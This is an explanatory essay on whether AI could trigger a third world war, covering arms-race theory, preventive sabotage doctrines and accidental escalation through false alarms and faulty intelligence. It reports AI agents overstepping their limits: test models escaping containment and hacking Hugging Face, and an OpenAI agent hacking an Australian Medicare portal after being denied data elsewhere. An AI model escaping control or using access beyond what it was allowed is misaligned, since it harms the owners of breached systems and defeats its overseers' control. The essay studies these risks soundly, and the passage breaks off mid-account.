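# Could AI trigger a third world war? The warning weighed against terrorism, economic crisis and climate change

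## What the warning says and what it is being compared with

For about a decade, technologists, scholars and officials have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could start a third world war, either because countries compete to build it or because armed forces use it. Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the best-known version on Twitter on 4 September 2017: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo" (in my opinion). He named China and Russia, and expected every country with strong computer science to join the competition soon. In another post he wrote that an AI, rather than a national leader, might start the war if it judged a pre-emptive strike the "most probable path to victory". Gajanan (2017), in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*, likened this scenario to *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer nearly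 starts a nuclear war.

Musk was replying to Russian president Vladimir Putin, who three days earlier had told schoolchildren that AI was the future of all humankind and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). But according to AP's *Putin* (2017), he also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and he promised that Russia would share its know-how.

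Musk's warning ranked threats from the start. TurnTo23's *Elon Musk predicts World War III* quotes him as writing that North Korea, which was testing nuclear weapons at the time, "should be low on our list of concerns for civilizational existential risk".

By 2026 the warning comes from a much more varied group, most of whom word it more carefully. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, expected AI to bring the next 9/11, the next global financial crisis and the next pandemic, and added more tentatively that it "might even be the next world war". In July more than 200 people met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear war, including Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons researchers and experts from the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Their declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates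 Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), described a worsening nuclear arms race and "an equally dangerous AI race". It also warned that once militaries put AI into their nuclear systems, people may have hardly any time to think in a crisis, or no say at all. Alexander Dynkin, president of IMEMO, a Moscow institute for international relations, told a radio audience that military use is AI's main danger. According to Life.ru's *Угроза ядерной войны*, he added that human miscalculation could cause a nuclear catastrophe as easily as an algorithm's error.

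Some governments talk about the race in the same terms but draw the opposite conclusion. President Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes as evidence that Washington already believes it is racing Beijing. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead, according to Ámbito's *¿Se puede detener la carrera armamentista de la inteligencia artificial?* Musk has moved the other way. Ferguson quotes him as answering "Dario is right" when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for developers to slow down.

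### What counts as a world war, and what counts as its cause

A world war is a war in which several great powers fight one another directly across more than one region. In the Second World War, for example, Germany, the Soviet Union, Britain, Japan and the United States fought in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific. A great-power war requires only two of the strongest states to fight each other directly, and it can stay in one place, as the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 did. If American and Chinese forces fought only in the Taiwan Strait, that would be a great-power war but not yet a world war. Because there have been only two undisputed world wars, most researchers count great-power wars instead. Published estimates of the chance of "world war" are therefore often estimates of great-power war, which is more common and can be much smaller in scale.

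The trigger of a war is the event that sets it off, such as the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914. The underlying cause is the rivalry that made war possible, which in 1914 was between two armed alliances that had feared each other for years. AI could be either, and Musk's posts describe it as both, with competition for AI as the rivalry and an AI's own decision as the trigger. The distinction matters because many different events can trigger a war when there is already plenty of rivalry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) counted military operations in three theatres during 2025 "under the shadow of nuclear weapons", each of which could have escalated. If a faulty AI report set off a war in one of them, AI would be the trigger, but it would be hard to say that something else would not have started the war eventually.

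Nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, is the main reason to doubt that any of these rivalries will end in a world war. It is the usual explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly during the Cold War. The threat works only if a country can still retaliate after an enemy strikes first. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, and the standard example is a missile submarine that the enemy cannot find. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues survey fear that advanced AI could undermine this capability by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such efforts.

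### How capable AI is in late 2026

Two terms for future AI recur in these arguments. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans at most intellectual tasks. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, but a single system that could do the work of both a tax lawyer and a bridge engineer would come close. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, such as a system that could plan better than any general staff and invent more than any laboratory. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might stand as far above us as we stand above frogs or fieldmice. Journalists often blur the two terms, and the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, for instance, treats them as synonyms. The difference matters for war because a rival with AGI has something like a large, cheap skilled workforce, while a rival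 with superintelligence may be able to disarm everyone else.

Today's systems already surpass experts at some work. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. In May, prediction markets had put the chance of that happening before 2030 at less than a third, Ámbito notes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios for *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that the models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Developers now run them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. In July more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders, quoted by Clarke, warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". Current systems still make elementary errors of fact, and some have broken into computers that nobody told them to enter. The 2026 International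 AI Safety Report, cited by Axios, judged that current systems could not escape human control altogether. To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who say AI could trigger a world war may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

They may mean that the race for AI will provoke an attack. If officials in Beijing or Washington became convinced that the other side was months away from superintelligence and, with it, permanent military dominance, they might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres while they still could. This would be a preventive attack, made to stop a rival becoming stronger later, rather than a pre-emptive one, made because the enemy seems about to strike. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors argued in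 2025 that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would invite such sabotage, as Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) recounts. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war before out of fear that a rival would pull decisively ahead, though they find it hard to picture either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Such an attack could happen without any software failure, and even if the AI were less powerful than the attacker believed.

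Or they may mean that people who rely on AI in a crisis will make a terrible mistake. The nearest thing to a real example happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the incident for CNN, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the details. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The system combined public material with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped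 the operation.

One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". According to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), the account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN did not say what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, it shows how a chatbot's error can pass for solid intelligence once it is in the usual format. It does not show that a world war was close, because China would have had to answer the boarding with force, the United States would have had to respond, and other powers would have had to join in. The title of Torres (2026), *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, skips all of those steps. An AI error about a nuclear attack could lead to a world war in fewer steps. Digi24 reports that Georgia Cole of Chatham House, a London research institute, described to journalists an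 AI that misreads signs of a nuclear attack and leads a head of government to retaliate against an attack that never happened. She said the target might then fire back before anyone had found the error.

The remaining possibility, raised in Musk's second post, is that an AI system acts on its own. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment escaped from it and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, takes this as evidence that advanced AI will pursue interests of its own. It is certainly evidence that AI agents can attack an outside organisation without orders. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause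 nuclear weapons to be used, because command systems have strict safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times, they added that this could change if militaries put AI into the chain of decision.

An AI that escaped human control might also do immense harm without starting a war between states, which is why Rendall and colleagues list loss of control separately from war. The most likely way for loss of control to cause a war is mistaken blame. OpenAI's agents have already hacked the government systems of Australia, an American ally, in one of many incidents that Torres collects. If the agents had broken into a Chinese military network instead, the Chinese government would have had to decide, perhaps quickly, whether the breach was a company's accident or an American attack.

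Each of these dangers needs a different remedy. A treaty to slow the AI race would do little about intelligence analysts' use of chatbots, and a rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch would not reassure a government that fears being overtaken.

### What "immediate" can mean

Much of the disagreement over priorities comes from the word "immediate", which people use in at least three senses. It can describe harm that is already happening, such as the fake accounts and disinformation campaigns that Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington told Digi24 AI now supports. It can describe harm that is possible soon, say within two years. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might within months be able to take over the internet, according to the Los Angeles Times. It can also describe harm that is further off but has to be prevented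 now. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly argued this way when it urged governments to act on AI "while the choice remains ours", and the usual argument for cutting carbon emissions is the same.

AI has not set off a world war, so the threat is not immediate in the sense of already happening. Such a war could come within two years, but people disagree about how probable that is. Those who want AI at the top of the list mostly argue from the need to act early, because agreements between rival nuclear powers take years to negotiate and AI is improving faster than that. Someone who calls terrorism more immediate because it is killing people today and someone who calls AI more immediate because the chance to restrain it may soon pass can both be right, since they mean different things by "immediate".

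### Terrorism, economic crisis and climate change

Terrorism is violence against civilians, usually by groups or individuals rather than states, that aims to frighten a wider public for a political end. An economic crisis is a sudden, deep fall in output, jobs or lending that spreads from one country to others. Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet, mainly from burning fossil fuels, and the heatwaves, floods and failed harvests it brings.

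Klare reports that Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax" and said that the people behind it were the same ones who warn about climate change, which he also considers a "hoax". Most of those who take the dangers seriously find that they overlap. The laureates at the Vatican expected AI to cause mass job losses and to sharpen economic competition between nuclear-armed states, which would make it a source of economic trouble as well as of war. Ferguson expects AI to be behind the next great terrorist attack and the next financial crash. Anyone who ranks these risks therefore has to decide whether to count an attack by terrorists who used a chatbot to design a pathogen under terrorism, under AI, or under both, which risks counting it twice.

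## The view that a race for advanced AI could lead to war

People who think the race itself could provoke an attack rely on theories of war much older than today's AI. Rendall and colleagues, who made this argument in October 2026, list war as one of three dangers of racing, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI.

### From arming to fighting

A state that arms to protect itself also makes its neighbours less safe, even if it does not intend to attack them. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. No world government can hold the state to a promise that its weapons are only for defence, so the neighbours arm too, and the first state then feels it needs more weapons. AI makes the problem worse because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. On a satellite photograph, a data centre used to design medicines looks much like one used to plan cyberattacks.

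In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. That year Dario Amodei, who now wants developers to slow down, wrote that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Supporters see such plans as protection against dictatorships. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the plans also give China and Russia good reason to fear for their own security.

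An arms race is not yet a war, though. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, still a standard work on the subject, Fearon (1995) asks why states don't settle when war is expensive for both sides. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can go to war instead. War costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything, so it is worth $30 to each side ($50 minus $20). Any split that gives both more than $30 is better than fighting. According to Fearon, the security dilemma does not explain why sensible leaders would miss such a deal. He finds two other explanations convincing, and both apply to AI.

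One reason two sides may fight rather than settle is that they disagree about who is stronger. If they are dividing $100 and each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war, so no split can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because each side knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and each has reasons to bluff or keep quiet. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan could not convince Russia of its strength by announcing it, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

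A country's AI capability is even harder to judge from outside than its army. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellites can show roughly how much computing power a country has, but not what its computers are running. Developers may also keep their best models to themselves. Rendall and colleagues add that one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

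### When a promise is not enough

Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, applies even if both sides agree on who is stronger. Suppose they also agree that one of them will soon be much stronger. The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is weak, so it promises to be moderate later. But once it is strong, nothing will force it to keep the promise, and its rival knows this. The declining state may then prefer to fight now, either because it expects an invasion or just because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

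In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where it was competing with Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon argues that this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

Superintelligence could make the problem extreme, because a state strong enough to ignore every other state could also ignore every treaty it had signed. The forum essay therefore argues that other countries could accept a state's superintelligence if they had a guarantee about how the state would use it. If the owner could bind itself to share the benefits, most governments would much prefer that to risking nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might eventually help states make binding commitments,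 but a government would need that help before its rival's breakthrough.

### An illustration with numbers

This example uses Fearon's method with invented numbers. Two states, A and B, are in a dispute over something whose total value, now and in future, is 1. B would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war today, but A is about to make a breakthrough in AI that will permanently reduce that chance to 0.3. War would do B damage worth 0.1, and B values each period at 0.9 times the one before.

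If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

If B waits, A can offer it everything in dispute for the one period before the breakthrough, which is worth 0.1. After that, A has no reason to give B more than B could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Because this comes a period later, it is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 today. Waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, so B attacks.

Yet both states would do better with a permanent split of 0.65 for B and 0.35 for A than with war. If war also lowers A's payoff by 0.1, A can expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting today. The only obstacle to the split is that A cannot commit to honouring it after the breakthrough.

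Now suppose that A has nuclear weapons and that the harm to B from war would be 0.9. Fighting now is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 to B, which is worse than giving up everything without a fight. Waiting is worth up to 0.1, because B still enjoys the period before the breakthrough even if A takes everything afterwards. So B waits. With these odds, B would fight only if the harm from war were below 0.6.

But nuclear retaliation is not certain. Katzke and Futerman argue that an attacker might expect a strike with cyberweapons or conventional missiles to stay limited. If B saw a one-in-four chance that its attack would lead to nuclear war, with a loss of 0.9, and otherwise expected a loss of 0.1, its average loss would be 0.3. Attacking would then be worth 0.4 and waiting at most 0.1, so B would again choose to attack.

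The speed of the change matters as well. If war again costs 0.1 but B's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in ten steps of 0.04, waiting is at first worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.604 to B, slightly more than fighting. A can also offer B enough to keep the peace at every later step, so B ends up just as weak as before, but without a war.

### Brundage on the danger of speed

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the pace of AI development is the danger. He wrote a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by specialists in AI and international relations. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would be better and cheaper than people at almost every valuable task that can be done on a computer.

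Brundage argues that AI companies cut corners because building AI safely takes time and being first brings an advantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers once might have had months with a new model, but now they often get days or a few weeks. Brundage expects governments to do the same as they bring AI into their armed forces, because each will find it intolerable to be slower than the others.

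He describes two kinds of war that could follow. In a "flash war", automated systems on both sides would respond to each other faster than people could intervene, as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market flash crash. In the other, a government would attack because it believed a rival was close to an AI that could cancel out the attacker's nuclear deterrent. He calls this pre-emptive war, although "preventive" is the more usual term.

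He thinks the usual reasons for calm are weaker here. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop the idea of mutual destruction, set up contacts between their armed forces and agree on ways to build confidence. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, or leaders could believe that it was about to. He wants common safety and security standards, a way to check that everyone follows them, and rewards for taking part.

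Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same collection, draws nearly the opposite lesson. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else has, so faster and more open development could be safer. Both could be right about the danger they describe. But a race is likely to be fast and secretive, because a state that thinks it is ahead has good reason to hide how it got there.

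### Peace through the threat of sabotage

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which warns against trying to win too completely. The paper argues that if Washington gathered its best researchers and chips in the desert to build a superintelligence, China would see the site from space and would not simply wait, because it would be in danger whether the Americans succeeded or lost control of what they had built.

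Governments and thinkers have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the form that nuclear deterrence took in the Cold War. Under MAIM, any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. The authors describe a ladder of ways to do this:

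- Spies find out what the project is doing.
- Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the chips or the model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment.
- Open cyberattacks shut down the cooling systems or the power supply.
- Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre, though the authors think this would probably be unnecessary.
- In desperate circumstances, the rival threatens something unrelated to AI or widens the conflict.

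They expect this to bring stability because sabotage is much easier than defence. No one can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Putting one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still bribe the staff, hack the computers or sabotage construction. A government that understands this has little reason to start a project that its rivals will wreck. If governments share this understanding, the result may be a stalemate that delays superintelligence, even without a treaty.

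Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this balance to maintain itself. They want understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable. They also want governments to say clearly which actions would lead to which responses, to put data centres far from cities, and to develop better cyberattacks so that nobody has to use missiles.

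In the illustration, MAIM is meant to give B a way to stop the breakthrough without having to choose between war and decline. This works only while the lower steps of the ladder, such as hacking and sabotage, remain effective. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only threat left would be missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls dangerously unstable.

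### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. Supporters of the race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If they are right, the Chinese government will see an American project as a threat to China's survival and will have the best possible reason to attack.

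They argue that there are three ways out of this trap, none of them attractive. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race for the United States to win. The United States might keep its project secret, but it would have to hide huge data centres, their electricity use, their supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

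Spying makes matters worse. The United States gains little from the race if Chinese agents can steal the results, but China has more reason to use force if they cannot.

Katzke and Futerman think the race for advanced AI is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other will. Many people instead see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and they conclude that racing is tragic but unavoidable. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

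However, the conclusion depends on the payoffs, which are assumptions. A government that thought winning alone was worth 12 would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman reply that a lone winner would still risk war and loss of control, and that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could overthrow democracy at home. Someone who thinks those risks are small will not accept the payoffs.

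*Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Manhattan Trap* both reject a rush to build superintelligence but propose different alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty that has neither inspections nor a threat of force behind it, so their plan relies on sabotage. Katzke and Futerman think that inspections are feasible and that the danger of war would be states' main reason to comply. Both proposals depend on data centres being big and easy to see. If better methods made it possible to build superintelligence on modest hardware, rivals would struggle to find a project to inspect or sabotage.

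### What the argument depends on

The case for preventive war depends on AI giving a rival a large advantage. Even if AI doubled a country's economic growth, other nuclear powers could still defend themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state coerce others without threatening their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave others unable to defend themselves. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly justify risking nuclear war to prevent it, and Fearon doubts that AI could provide one.

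The advantage also has to arrive suddenly. If it came slowly, rivals could build their own systems, steal the leader's or strike a series of small bargains, as in the ten-step version of the illustration. Those who expect a sudden change usually expect AI to take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. Developers say they may be close to automating their research, so this premise looks more plausible than it did in 2024. But an army would still have to build and deploy whatever the AI invented, which would give rivals some time to respond.

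Finally, leaders have to believe all this. The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Brundage and Kreps, stresses that a false belief is enough. The belief of the side that expects to lose matters most. If the United States is ahead, that side is China, and there is little public evidence that Beijing sees AI this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious attempt to build either would require. Chinese officials tend to compare AI to electricity or the steam engine. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing. Washington is divided. Several of President Biden's advisers believed that whoever reached AGI first would dominate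 for good, whereas Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

This is the weakest of the three premises at present, but it could change much faster than the technology. American talk of a race may help to convince Beijing that there is one. In the summer of 2025 the White House published an AI plan, which it opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that this line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

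## The view that AI could turn a crisis into a world war by mistake

Many researchers worry more about a war that nobody chooses than about a deliberate attack over the AI race. They ask what would happen in an already dangerous crisis, such as a clash near Taiwan, if AI misled one side about events or left its leaders no time to check the facts.

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2025) makes this case and describes two ways a state can escalate without meaning to. Escalation is inadvertent if the state acts on purpose but crosses a line it did not know its rival had drawn. It is accidental if it results from an error or an unauthorised act.

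AI in conventional forces could cause either a nuclear or a conventional war, because armed forces often use the same equipment for both. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads. In 2020 SIPRI judged that AI was unlikely to trigger nuclear use by itself, but warned that armed forces could escalate a crisis by adopting it too early.

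### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack. According to Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, published by Chatham House, he thought it unlikely that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and little tested. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. His superiors reprimanded him for ignoring protocol.

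If Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to believe him and order retaliation. He stopped the error before it reached them, using knowledge that did not come from the sensors. SIPRI argued in 2025 that AI could not yet question its data in this way. A language model of late 2026 could easily produce Petrov's argument about the five missiles. It is much harder to know whether it would do so reliably because, as Messmer points out, there have been few nuclear crises from which a system could learn. She adds that the reasoning of a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, is difficult to explain. An officer who doubted its alarm might therefore be unable to check the reasoning behind it.

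American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, according to a count cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). People checked and dismissed every one.

### An illustration: why most alarms are false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real nuclear attack comes once in 1,000 years, and that an early-warning system never misses one but also raises one false alarm a year. In 1,000 years it will raise 1,001 alarms, of which one is real, so any given alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real.

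Suppose that AI cuts the number of false alarms tenfold. In 1,000 years there would then be 100 false alarms and one real one, so an officer who believed every alarm would still be wrong about 99% of the time.

Fewer false alarms also mean fewer chances to make a mistake, so the improvement could make everyone safer. Whether it does depends on how much people trust the system, and people tend to defer to machines that are usually right. If officers believed one false alarm in 1,000 from the old system, it would mislead them once in 1,000 years. The new system would mislead them just as often if they believed one false alarm in 100, and more often if they believed a larger share.

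A crisis makes an alarm harder to dismiss. If tension made an attack a hundred times as likely, raising the rate to one every ten years, one in 11 of the old system's alarms would be real, compared with one in two of the new system's. Leaders would have good reason to take the new system's alarms seriously, even though half would still be false.

### Less time to decide

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade. Leaders might not have that long if a rival could use AI to find targets and plan strikes in minutes. Kempkey and colleagues cite *Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines*, a 2022 article by the political scientist James Johnson, on the worry that decisions made at machine speed leave no room for the human judgement that has calmed past crises.

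A crisis could escalate by mistake even if humans made every decision. SIPRI's researchers worry more that decision-support systems will shape what leaders believe than that AI will replace leaders. These systems may organise data, forecast events or recommend actions, but they do not act themselves. They may be very good at predicting where a missile will land, which is a matter of physics, and much worse at judging whether the enemy who fired it intends to fire another. A president who has ten minutes to decide and cannot see how the system reached its answer may have little real control over the decision, despite having the formal authority to make it.

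The danger depends on a country's nuclear arrangements. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles have landed. In both countries a single leader can give the order. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India usually store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would have longer to discover a mistake. Nuclear powers also understand deterrence differently, and Zatsepina (2026), who studies the case of Russia, argues that they could misread each other more easily once AI makes decisions faster and harder to explain.

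Leaders who fear that AI could expose their submarines and missile launchers might also fire their nuclear weapons early rather than lose them. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. In 2024 Russia added drones to the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons, though it has not used any so far. SIPRI's researchers expect most large, varied arsenals to survive such attacks in the near term. They are more concerned about smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

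### What armed forces already do with AI

The best-documented military use of AI is in choosing targets. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a Financial Times account of the American campaign against Iran. The Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, or about one every three minutes. Its commanders used Maven, a Palantir system that combines military data, and Anthropic's Claude. The newspaper cited the bombing of a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab as an illustration of the risks.

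Ferguson thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's part in the campaign but still frighten America's adversaries. If he is right, the reports could make a crisis more dangerous even if the software did less than people think. American officials have done little to calm those fears. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a strategy to build an "AI-first warfighting force".

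Both sides in the war in Ukraine also use AI. Kempkey and colleagues report that a Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and picks out roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry computer modules that recognise a target in the last part of the flight.

Intelligence analysts use chatbots too, as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 showed. There is far less public evidence about early warning. Writing in 2025, Messmer treated AI in early-warning systems as a future prospect that could help or harm. In 2024 Chernavskikh, a SIPRI researcher, listed the obstacles to using advanced AI in nuclear forces, including unreliable output, poor data and the danger of cyberattack. Secrecy makes it hard to tell how far governments have since overcome them. The argument that AI could start a war through a false alarm therefore rests on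 reasoning and history, whereas there is direct evidence that AI helps to choose targets and has misled an intelligence analyst.

### Weapons that clash without orders

An autonomous weapon could attack the wrong target without anyone ordering it to. Kempkey and colleagues worry most about proxy wars, in which outside powers arm opposing sides. A drone bought by one side might mistake an American or Russian aircraft for an enemy's and shoot it down.

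Older automated weapons have made this kind of error. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several aircraft, even though it had human operators. The aircraft were American or allied, so nobody had a reason to retaliate. In 2025 Messmer still regarded fully autonomous lethal weapons as a fairly remote possibility. Kempkey and colleagues say that no army has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms, although the components are improving quickly.

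One accidental attack would not have to lead to war, especially if it destroyed only a machine. In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying it would have killed people over an unmanned aircraft. But in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) suggest that governments may be more willing to start fighting if machines do most of it and few of their own people die. The three work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

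### Faked evidence

Generative AI has made it cheap to produce convincing video and audio of events that never happened. During a standoff at sea, a fake recording of an admiral ordering his ships to fire could spread before anyone checked it. Kempkey and colleagues cite research which found that deepfakes could be used to fabricate a provocation, hide who was behind it and use up the time leaders needed to decide. They also note that 75% of United Nations peacekeepers say disinformation affects their safety, though that figure is not limited to AI fakes.

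Most research on disinformation concerns its effect on the public, and Kempkey and colleagues treat its effect on relations between great powers as a hypothesis. Governments have satellites, intercepted messages and direct lines to one another, so a fake is unlikely to fool them for long. It might do more damage by enraging the public, because a leader who knows a video is false may still find it hard to back down when millions of people believe it. Technical standards for recording where a picture came from could help if enough companies adopt them.

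### A cyberattack blamed on the wrong state

Launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics make it almost impossible to hide who carried out a nuclear attack. Generous and colleagues fear that AI will make other attacks much harder to trace, including sophisticated cyberattacks. An attacker who expects to escape detection has less reason to hold back, and the victim may retaliate against the wrong country. Generous and colleagues think that AI-assisted hostile acts short of war could turn a minor crisis into a major war, skipping the usual stages of escalation.

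A state that correctly identifies its attacker could still misread the purpose of the attack. SIPRI gives the example of a state that uses AI to attack a satellite system supporting both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim could wrongly conclude that the attacker was trying to disable its nuclear deterrent.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how an AI agent can break into a computer system with no state behind it.

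The earlier one took place in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent read some internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

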